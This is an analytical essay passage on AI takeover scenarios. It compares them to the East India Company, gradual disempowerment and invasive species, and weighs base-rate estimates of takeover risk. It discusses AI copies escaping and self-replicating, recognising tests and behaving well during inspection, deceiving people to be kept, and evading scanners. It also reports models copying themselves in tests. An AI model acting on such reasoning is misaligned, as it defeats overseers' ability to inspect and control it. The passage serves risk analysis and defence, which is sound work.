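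Whether such a takeover can be reversed depends on who is trying to reverse it. At present people are in Parliament's position, because AI systems depend on them for money, electricity and legal permission. If AI systems came to control their own income, power supply and weapons, people would be in Bengal's position. A formal right to withdraw the AI's authority might not help them. Shah Alam had granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's revenues in return for tribute, but when it stopped paying him in the early 1770s, he could not force it to pay.

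The comparison probably also understates the risk to the developer. The Company's officials were Britons who hoped to retire to Britain with a fortune, so few had any reason to break with it. Copies of an AI with an unintended aim would have no such tie to their developer.

### Aims that no member holds

The directors in London had not ordered Clive to make the Company a ruler, and many of them thought that wars were bad for trade. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but knows more and wants something different. An organisation can also reach a decision that most of its members oppose, even if they are all honest. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how. Suppose three directors agree to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable:

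| | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on safety and profit separately and then applies its rule, it launches the product even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The voting procedure causes this decision, and there is no dishonest director to replace.

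Large firms can also do things that no single person could do or fully understand, such as designing an airliner, yet governments regulate them. This is some evidence that people can oversee a system more capable than any one of them. Volkswagen's engineers tried to evade regulation by writing software that recognised an official emissions test and made the car run cleanly only during the test. In 2013 a small team at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads. Its 2014 report showed that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company made excuses for more than a year, then confessed after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models.

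The researchers and regulators didn't need to be better engineers than Volkswagen's, because they had independent instruments, a test that the software didn't recognise, and the power to withhold an approval that the company needed. In the common scenario, the developer could test copies of the AI in conditions that look like ordinary work, and cut off their computing power if they misbehaved. But a capable AI might recognise tests far better than a car's software can. And if the developer used some copies to check others, those checks wouldn't be independent.

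Firms are also easier to oversee than AI systems because they consist of people. Employees can resign, refuse orders or talk to a journalist, and a firm can't plan much faster than its staff can hold meetings. If a firm replaced most of its staff with AI, it would lose many of these checks, even if its legal form didn't change and its owners were still human.

### Control that nobody seizes

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry to the whole of society. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tries to take it. People now influence all three deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. All three also depend on human workers, officials and soldiers, and this dependence creates an incentive to keep people alive and reasonably content. As AI takes over the work, both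 the dependence and people's deliberate control weaken. *Position*, the conference version of the paper, gives the example of a state that is funded mainly by taxes on AI profits and so has little incentive to represent its citizens.

Losses in one area can lead to losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on changing the law. Protecting people in one area can also make them depend more on another. If people live on payments that the state funds by taxing AI companies, they need the state to keep taxing and paying even when they cannot pressure it.

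Competition can shift decisions to AI even if no firm changes its policy. Suppose that half of an economy consists of firms where a person approves every major decision, and that these grow by 5 per cent a year. The other half leave such decisions to AI and grow by 10 per cent. After 20 years the second group makes up 72 per cent of the economy, and after 50 years 91 per cent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, raises the related concern that if people working with AI outcompete people working alone, but produce work that reflects human values less well, more and more of the important work will reflect those values less well.

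*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains why firms might stop checking AI's work. AI can produce far more than people have time to check. Suppose a check costs a firm $20 and prevents errors that would cost the firm $10 and other people $30. Skipping the check leaves the firm $10 better off but society as a whole $20 worse off. A liability rule that made the firm pay for the full $40 of harm would make checking worthwhile. Without strict liability rules and shared systems for checking, the paper predicts that firms' neglect of checking would lead to a "Hollow Economy", with a great deal of activity and little human control.

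None of this requires anyone to attempt a takeover. Multiplying the chance of an attempt by its chance of success would therefore miss this route, as would the records of coups, insurgencies and conquests. A single AI could also bring about the same result on purpose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI aiming at human welfare could rationally erode people's power to overrule it, without competition or a hostile goal.

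People might willingly leave many decisions to AI and remain able to take them back, and a handover of this kind would not be a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic means of restoring it, which is close to Kokotajlo's test for when a conquest is final. By that test, Parliament never permanently lost control of the East India Company, but Shah Alam never regained control of Bengal's revenues.

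### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes the losses worse but none that slows them, and their societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI, perhaps causing major upheaval before the most advanced systems arrive. The history of the British monarchy supports him. It took a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II to end the monarch's say over tax rates, although the loss of power can look quiet today because officials still collect taxes in the king's name.

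One reply is that people might not notice what they were losing. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changed the culture, people would feel that their tastes had changed and see no reason to resist. This is possible but very hard to test, because contentment would count as evidence of the problem. The argument also applies only to culture, since the paper accepts that people can in principle recognise economic and political losses. Jedlička is probably right that people would notice losing their wages or their vote, but they might be unable to reverse the loss, as the rebels of 1857 were.

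In the most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the capital, and the owners are people. Many people could lose their influence, but power would end up with a small group of owners, executives and officials rather than with AI. The post's guess is that an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as humanity as a whole losing power despite having solved the technical problem of aligning AI.

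In a 2026 essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit answers economists who make similar assumptions. He points out that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that it means little unless the state can and will enforce it. He also doubts that people's preferences would stay their own, and compares people dealing with much more capable AI to five-year-olds dealing with their parents.

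The essay shows only that ownership might fail to protect people. If the AI systems that kept the records and helped the police did what the law required, the owners would probably keep their power. That partly supports the critic, who thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge.

The critic also doubts that a few dozen powerful people, with honest and very capable AI advisers, would compete until they had all lost control. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve such collective problems. For example, the AI diplomats of small states in an arms race might make cleverer threats instead of making peace. He wasn't certain, and thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as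 everyone becomes more intelligent. The shareholders facing the $90 offer understood their situation perfectly and still sold, so they needed a binding vote rather than better advice.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving most of the work until later, when people will have had time to understand the problem and will have powerful AI to help them. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* casts doubt on this by questioning whether today's institutions are still good enough at noticing and correcting their own mistakes. If they are not, Kulveit and colleagues started from too optimistic a picture, and waiting is riskier than it looks. The history of the East India Company suggests, more specifically, that people can safely wait only while AI systems still depend on something people control. Parliament acted late but could still succeed because the Company needed its loan.

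The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", corporations that AI systems would run and people would own, partly so that the law could hold someone liable for what AI agents do. It answers the objection that this would hasten human disempowerment by arguing that the profits of automation will go somewhere anyway, and that owners won't want to let an AI spend their assets on its own aims. But owners can prevent that only if they know what the AI is doing. Volkswagen's shareholders lost a lot of money because of a fraud that most of them knew nothing about. If owners couldn't supervise their A-corps, competition would determine which ones grew, whatever the owners had intended. Ecologists study a similar process in invasive species, which multiply faster than anything in their new habitat can check them.

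## Takeover by an invasive species

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in south-eastern Australia, imported 24 rabbits from England and released them on his estate for hunting. Within about 50 years their descendants had spread across much of the continent. The rabbits ate, bred and moved on without any plan to colonise Australia, and nothing there killed them fast enough to stop them.

Coups, insurgencies and conquests all require someone who wants power. If an AI takeover could happen the way the rabbits' did, proof that AI systems don't want power would be much less reassuring. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks describes dangerous AI agents "as selfish or an invasive species", and contrasts this with the view that we need to worry only about a single system in a leading laboratory.

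### How often invaders succeed

Ecologists divide an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread. People first carry a species beyond its native range, on purpose or by accident, for example in a ship's ballast water. Some of the animals or plants then get into the wild. They become established if they reproduce well enough to persist without new arrivals, and they spread if their offspring colonise new areas.

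In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter described the tens rule, under which about one in ten imported species gets into the wild, one in ten of those becomes established, and one in ten established species becomes a pest. They used "one in ten" to mean 5 to 20 per cent. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer (2005) found much higher rates for mammals, birds and freshwater fish that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species became established, and about half of those spread.

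| | Introduced species that become established | Established species that go on to spread or become pests | Introduced species that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tens rule** | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| **Jeschke and Strayer** | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A fivefold difference at each step becomes a 25-fold difference over two steps. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since a species can spread without becoming a pest. In 2023 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, counted over 37,000 established alien species and found evidence of harm from over 3,500 of them, or nearly one in ten. Vertebrates may also do better than most plants and insects because people often chose species suited to their new home. Naturalists were probably less likely to record failed releases, which would inflate any success rate.

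The rate also depends on whether we count species or introductions. Rabbits arrived in Australia with the first British colonists in 1788, and people imported them at least 90 more times before Austin did. A genetic study by Alves and colleagues (2022) traced the invasion mainly to Austin's shipment. The success rate for rabbits is therefore only about one in ninety if we count introductions, even though the species succeeded.

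Repeated introductions generally improve a species' chances. If each release had an independent 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting population, 50 releases would have a 64 per cent chance of founding at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But some releases have better chances than others. Alves and colleagues think Austin's rabbits succeeded because they had wild ancestry, whereas many of the earlier imports were tame breeds. Similarly, many weak AI models might escape and soon disappear before a more capable one escaped and survived. The earlier failures would be poor evidence about the later model.

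Some invasive species are harmless for a long time before they spread. Ingo Kowarik (1995) studied introduced trees and shrubs in Brandenburg, the region around Berlin, and found that an average of 147 years passed between a species' arrival and its spread. A plant may not spread until the climate warms, a pollinator arrives or enough gardeners plant it. AI systems can multiply in minutes, so their lags could be far shorter. But if there is any lag, a harmless first year is only weak evidence that a new system is safe, especially while its tools and computing power keep changing.

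### Extinctions and eradications

IPBES found that invasive species played a part in 60 per cent of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16 per cent. These are shares of extinctions, so they don't give the chance that an invasion will cause one, let alone the chance that AI will. Most of the damage has been on islands, where native species often evolved without predators like the invaders. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and eliminated ten of the island's twelve native forest bird species.

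Invasive species, such as the snakes on Guam, don't govern the places they invade, so the invasion model fits a takeover in which AI systems crowd people out better than one in which they give orders. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes how this crowding out could happen. People and AI systems share resources, so systems that copied themselves efficiently would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. This would amount to a takeover only if the losses were so great that people could no longer decide what happened to them.

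People have a good record of removing invasive animals from islands. Spatz and colleagues (2022) counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates on 998 islands, and 88 per cent succeeded. But conservationists choose islands where they expect to succeed, and the sea keeps new animals from replacing the dead ones. The worldwide record against diseases is much worse. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

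Early action can make eradication possible even where no coastline confines the species. In 1984 a biologist found about a square metre of the tropical seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* off Monaco. Nobody removed it, and it spread across thousands of hectares of the Mediterranean seabed. When divers found the same seaweed in a Californian lagoon in 2000, a team covered it with tarpaulins within weeks and pumped chlorine underneath. The seaweed was gone by 2006, and eradicating it cost about $7 million.

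### When a small population dies out

Early eradication can succeed even if it misses a few individuals, because some species do badly in small groups. Scattered animals may fail to find mates or defend themselves. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. When it is strong, a population shrinks below a critical size and grows only above it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that cooperate to break into computers and start more agents there.

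In their model, N agents make a joint attempt that succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new agents for each existing one. Over the same period a fraction μ of the agents disappears, for instance because defenders shut them down. The expected change in the population is

N × (κp(N) − μ)

so it grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If the agents worked alone, their chance of success wouldn't depend on how many others there were, and there would be no critical size. If they share discoveries, each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β), where β measures the gain from collaboration. Suppose a laboratory has tested a group of n agents and found that it succeeds with probability s. The critical size is then

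C = n × [(1 − s) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, but the population needs a 20 per cent success rate to grow. β is 0.035, so each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent. The critical size, above which the population grows, is about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that a population of a thousand would shrink too.

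Small changes in the assumptions change this threshold a lot. If the 16 agents succeeded 12 per cent of the time, the threshold would fall to about 244. If defenders removed agents faster, so that growth required a 25 per cent success rate, it would rise to about 2,900.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model and don't know whether any current population is near a threshold. They assume an endless supply of computers to break into, and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. If either assumption is wrong, growth would be slower. Their practical point still holds, because developers use much larger groups of agents than they have tested. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published tests of groups on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually, in controlled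 conditions, and measuring how their success changes.

### Domesticated or feral?

Whether AI could become an invader depends partly on how it evolves. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how well variants survive and reproduce. Hendrycks argues that competition between developers will meet these conditions and favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding also meets these conditions, and has produced many meek and obedient animals. They think the crucial question is who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy and which to discard, they argue, AI is domesticated and its traits depend on what its breeders want.

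This doesn't make AI safe. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select AI systems for lethality, as people have bred dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be gravely dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control. Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of the second kind. Parasites evolved there, along with parasites of the parasites. TechRadar ran the headline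 *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, although the examples it reports are bacteria and pests that evolved resistance.

Müller and colleagues think selecting for useful traits is less reassuring with AI than with animals. Breeding cows for milk didn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help them escape. An AI also wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to harm them, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

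They also argue that imperfect control is self-defeating. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 feral copies can evade a scanner that catches 99 per cent of the rest. After one sweep, about 20 copies remain, and half of them can evade the scanner. If these multiply back to 1,000, a second sweep leaves about 505, nearly all of them evaders. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports their conclusion that human control over AI reproduction has to be centralised and complete.

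That conclusion is too strong if the Allee effect applies, because 20 survivors might be too few to persist. The argument also requires variation among the copies, because the scanner would either catch nearly all identical copies or miss them all. But an AI that could rewrite its own code would quickly produce that variation.

Maarten Boudry, the philosopher who wrote *The Selfish Machine?* with Friederich, replied to Müller and colleagues in a PNAS commentary called *Domesticated, Not Feral*, and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He mainly objects that they exaggerate how close the danger is. They describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify themselves, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry responds that researchers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

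Müller and colleagues also argued that when anyone can download and modify a model, nobody is in charge of breeding it. Boudry answers that thousands of uncoordinated breeders also produced dogs and medieval crops. Chess programs also now play far better than any person without having become harder to control.

If some AI systems did go feral, Boudry would expect an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That fairly describes parasites and hosts with a long shared history, but newly introduced parasites can be much more harmful. Scheele and colleagues (2019) linked a fungal disease, which people have spread around the world by trading amphibians, to declines in 501 species and the presumed extinction of 90. Feral AI would be new to everyone,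 so the fungus seems the closer comparison, although humans, unlike amphibians, can develop technical defenses.

Australia's later campaign against its rabbits partly supports both views. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which at first killed over 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common and the rabbits were evolving resistance, much as Müller and colleagues would predict. But rabbit numbers didn't return to their old peak, and neither the people nor the rabbits won for good, which is the kind of outcome Boudry expects.

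### The answer to Boudry

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle. They argue that if society could collapse, regulators should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They also say that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. An AI that deceived people might gain leverage over them and use it to become able to reproduce. They add that current models have copied themselves in tests, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

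In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology, and he blames the principle for deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have prevented. He also points out that breeders have always judged animals and plants by outward traits, without understanding their genetics. The breeding comparison is less comforting than he suggests. *The Selfish Machine?* itself mentions that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, and unlike a potato, a dangerous AI might be able to copy itself onto other computers.

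Boudry argues that a language model has nothing to gain from deception, because deceiving people doesn't affect its future copies. But that depends on how people use the model. If a company keeps the agents whose work looks good and replaces the others, deception can help an agent get kept, even if the agent has no interest in its future.

Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so they disagree mainly about urgency. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, through accident or malice. Müller and colleagues don't claim that this has happened yet.

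### Evolution in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection could change AI agents that knew nothing about it. Each run began with 20 agents that used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour. In each of 25 rounds, all agents received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

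In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Bankrupt agents dropped out, and the language model replaced each one by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or whether their answers were right. In a third, neutral condition, the researchers removed and copied agents at random. They ran each condition ten times.

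| | Accuracy in first round | Accuracy in last round | Tokens per answer in first round | Tokens per answer in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors cost money** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Tokens cost money** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the second market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Prompts that told agents to skip their working kept them solvent for longer, but agents that did so usually got the answer wrong. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

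Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, although the change wasn't statistically significant. Rewording alone may have improved the prompts, so selection may not explain the whole rise to 94 per cent. The fall to 10 per cent is better evidence of selection because it went against that trend.

The study used one model and an artificial task, and people wrote the market's rules, so Boudry could fairly call these agents domesticated. None of them became power-hungry either. But wrong answers spread even though nobody had selected for them, because they were correlated with brevity, which the market rewarded. Breeders can therefore get traits they never wanted, and an unintended aim could spread the same way if it usually came with something customers paid for.

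### Measuring the risk

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems, but argue that regulators can't enforce it without measurable thresholds. They want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" and to assess five properties:

- whether the system can start new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
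- whether anything changes them along the way, such as fine-tuning or self-modification
- whether rewards, market performance or evasion favour some variants over others
- whether it has access to outside resources, such as cloud computing or robots.

Rana and Singh would have developers record each system's ancestry, as breeders keep pedigrees, and release a system only if it met explicit limits. For example, a system could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and its developer would have to be able to revoke every variant. These rules are clear enough to audit, but it is harder to say how much inherited variation is too much, and Rana and Singh don't propose a figure.

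*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Crawley and Tanaka's model suggests that a regulator might also track measures such as how quickly defenders remove unauthorised agents and how many new ones each successful break-in can support. Measures like these apply to whole populations, so nobody has to work out what an individual AI wants. But they are only as good as the models behind them, and AI researchers have no record like the centuries of real invasions that ecologists can check their models against.

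### Spread without a plan

In the common scenario, transport and introduction have already happened, because firms and government departments have installed copies of the AI. Suppose customers keep the copies that finish the most work and give those copies' prompts and memories to new ones. If the copies with the unintended aim also tended to ignore interruptions, they might finish more work and become more common. They wouldn't need to contact one another, or even know that other copies shared the aim.

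If such copies began as 1 per cent of the total and grew 20 per cent faster each month than the rest, they would make up half after about 25 months. A search for conspirators would find nobody. Customers could reverse the change if they noticed it and could manage without those copies.

The main defences are inspection at entry and early eradication. Before releasing each new version, a developer could hold it in isolation, test copies of it alone and in large groups, and check what it had inherited. If an unauthorised copy turned up, the lesson of Monaco is to remove it before arguing about its origin or goals.

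How strict the inspection should be depends partly on which success rate is right. A complete ban blocks 99 harmless introductions for every harmful one if 1 per cent end badly, but only three if 25 per cent do. Boudry's complaint about the downsides of precaution is therefore much stronger under the tens rule than under Jeschke and Strayer's rates. Neither rate comes from AI systems, and a very harmful invader could justify a ban even at 1 per cent.

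### An invader that can plan

Unlike the rabbits that invaded Australia, an AI could read the quarantine rules meant to contain it. It might behave well during inspection, or wait to spread until it had enough copies to pass the critical size. It also might not have to wait for useful variations to arise. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could predict what it needed to replicate, then find the code and add it to itself.

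Boudry and Friederich conclude instead that an AI that could direct its own evolution would have no reason to leave it to blind selection, so we shouldn't assume that it would acquire an animal's instincts. Without blind selection, there is one less reason to expect the AI to be selfish, but defenders would also lose the time to respond that slow trial and error would give them.

Humans are the best-documented invaders that can plan. People settled New Zealand in about 1300 and wiped out the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within roughly two centuries. Although they planned their hunts, they probably did not plan the extinction. Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the total mass of mammals, according to a figure that Boudry and Friederich cite.

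Boudry accepts that humans are an exception to his rule that predators rarely eliminate their prey, but he describes the prehistoric extinctions as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and some large, dumb animals. He adds that feral AI systems would also have to compete with domesticated ones. This reply works only if the domesticated systems are as capable as the feral ones and are on our side, which some of them are not in the common scenario.

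Unlike conservationists, defenders against an AI takeover could redesign the invader. A developer can retrain a model, take away its tools or require an expiring key to run it, whereas nobody could recall Australia's rabbits and replace them with a breed that ate less. But redesign doesn't reach escaped copies, and it can also act as selection. If a developer retrains a model every time inspectors catch it misbehaving, the version that finally passes may be harmless or may only have become harder to catch. To tell which, inspectors would need tests that the developer had never used to guide retraining.

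## One scenario under five models

The five models differ on where a takeover attempt in the common scenario would start, how long it would take and what would stop it. In the table below, the company column is based on the East India Company rather than hostile acquisitions, because those need working courts. The durations come from history, and AI systems might be much faster.

| | Coup | Insurgency | Conquest | Company | Invasive species |
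|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the AI starts** | Inside ministries and the military | On hardware the developer can't reach | Outside, with few resources and some human allies | Inside firms and governments, as a supplier | Wherever customers run copies |
| **One trial** | One attempt to seize a government | One campaign | One expedition | One company | One species, or one introduction |
| **What counts as success** | Holding power for about a week | Winning the war, or at least some concessions | Ruling the territory | Authority that clients can't take back | A population that lasts and spreads |
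| **Typical duration** | Hours or days | About ten years | Two years in Mexico, 40 in Peru | Decades | Decades |
| **Reversibility** | Fairly high while the AI needs human workers | High, because escaped copies govern little | Low | High for anyone the AI depends on, low for everyone else | High at first, very low after it spreads |
| **Best defence** | Settling in advance who can shut systems down | Cutting off money and computing power | Easing conflict between human groups | Keeping control of something the AI needs | Inspection before release, and early removal |

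Several columns could apply at the same time, and an attempt could begin under one model and finish under another.

Some of these defences take much longer to prepare than others. A government could decide within weeks who may shut down its AI systems, but rival powers might need years to trust each other. The ability to cut off the AI's computing power would help under all five models, but least under conquest, where a rival government might keep supplying the AI.

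### Rates that count different things

Coups succeed about half the time, while the tens rule implies that only 1 per cent of introduced species become pests. These rates count different things, so they don't show that an AI takeover resembling a coup is fifty times as likely to succeed as one resembling a biological invasion. The coup rate is per attempt, the insurgency rate per campaign, the hostile acquisition rate per bid and the invasion rate per introduced species. A ten-year insurgency with hundreds of attacks counts as one trial, as does a coup that collapses in an afternoon.

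How often something happens depends on the number of trials as well as the success rate:

expected successes = number of trials × success rate per trial

The average country has about four coup attempts per century, and about two succeed. If 500 alien species reached the same country in a century (an invented figure), about five would become pests. Successful invasions would outnumber successful coups, even though each species was only a fiftieth as likely to succeed as a coup attempt.

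Even if the five records used the same units, success would mean something different under each model. For AI, we want the chance that one attempt in the common scenario would end in lasting control. None of the records contains that figure, so estimating it from any of them takes some judgement.

### Six other reference classes

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used historical evidence other than seizures of power to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that it would come to control. Superhuman here means that the AI outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. His report won a second prize in a contest for new arguments about AI, although Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges didn't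 endorse every conclusion in the winning entries.

These are his results for the first 50 years of such AI:

| Class | What he measured | Range | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | | | | |
| Newly capable species | Share of other species they wipe out | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance that asteroids, pandemics and similar threats kill everyone | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
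| Past inventions | Chance that a threatening invention causes extinction | 0.61 to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of an incident that kills eight billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| **Control of resources** | | | | |
| Newly capable species | Share of resources they capture | Near 0 to 50% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
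| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 4.7 to 50% | 20% | 29.4% |
| Past inventions | Chance that a major invention transforms the world | 1.25 to 17.8% | 13.67% | 9.17% |
| AI systems to date | Forecast share of the economy | 34.3 to 69.3% | 30.5% | 55.8% |

None of the six classes contains coups, insurgencies or conquests. Two overlap with the other models, since the species class includes mammals that invaded islands and another class includes companies. But he measured how much of the world's wealth companies own, not how they came to own it. He considered adding the disappearance of indigenous peoples but decided against it, because much of what he would have counted was assimilation rather than extinction. That is a good reason to leave it out of an estimate of extinction but a weaker one for an estimate of control, since peoples who survived by assimilating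 had often lost control of their land.

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to newly capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the other classes. Within each class, he started with equal weights, then gave less weight to figures that largely duplicated each other and occasionally more to one that seemed especially relevant. He kept extreme figures, but for the geometric means he replaced any 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value (winsorising). Otherwise, a single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero.

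Depending on how he combined the classes, the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 per cent. For AI control of current human resources, the range was 5 to 60 per cent, with averages from about 16 to 26 per cent. He thought the risk of an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie somewhere between the two ranges. He concluded that most of the classes don't support a chance of extinction above 50 per cent, but that the risk is too large to dismiss as remote.

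The second range is a share of resources, not the chance of an AI takeover, so 20 per cent could mean that AI controls a fifth of all resources or that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling all of them. The range also includes futures in which AI's control is good for people, whereas a takeover happens against their wishes.

Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough, and the table must contain a few errors, because in both rows for AI systems to date, one of the averages lies outside the range of the figures it averages. Those rows also rely on incident records and automation forecasts from 2023 or earlier, before AI agents had broken out of test environments.

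In the species class, the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only newly capable species, the extinction rate is 50 per cent. Freitas-Groff also divided this figure by eight, the number of great ape species, because he knew of no other great ape that had caused extinctions. This gives 6.25 per cent, and dividing by 450 primate species gives 0.11 per cent. The lower figures are relevant only if an animal such as a gorilla is a fair stand-in for a system more intelligent than any human. Freitas-Groff concedes that humans may be the exception because they are the most intelligent, in which case the 50 per cent figure is the better guide.

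### Two ways to average

For the resources that a newly capable species captures, the arithmetic mean is about 425 times the geometric mean, although both come from the same figures. To get the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converted each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), and then multiplied the odds instead of adding the probabilities. With n equally weighted figures, the formula is

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

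and the pooled probability is the pooled odds divided by one plus the pooled odds.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the chance of an event at 1 and 10 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 per cent. The odds are 1/99 and 1/9, and their geometric mean is about 1/30, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2 per cent. The gap widens if one figure is tiny:

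| Figures | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 10% and 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 10% and 0.0000000001% | 5% | 0.00003% |

The lowest figure for captured resources was about one in 13 billion, which pulls the geometric mean down. The averaging method also explains why the overall average for extinction was 3.75 per cent by the arithmetic method and 0.03 per cent by the geometric one. A figure close to 100 per cent pulls the geometric mean up. One of the figures for governments is the 99.9 per cent of people who are citizens of some state, which helps to explain why the geometric mean for that class is higher than the arithmetic mean.

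*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean when one of several models is roughly right and we don't know which. It adds that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't sum to 100 per cent. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50 per cent to a different one and 25 per cent to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome about 32.5 per cent, for a total of about 97 per cent.

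In the comments, defenders of the geometric method reply that it has produced better forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. One gives a counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

The geometric method works well when very low figures come from well-informed people, but few of the low figures in the species class do. One is based on the fact that humans and their domesticated species make up 0.016 per cent of the world's biomass, which is very weak evidence of how much an AI would control. The arithmetic mean is therefore better here, although a few high figures largely determine it.

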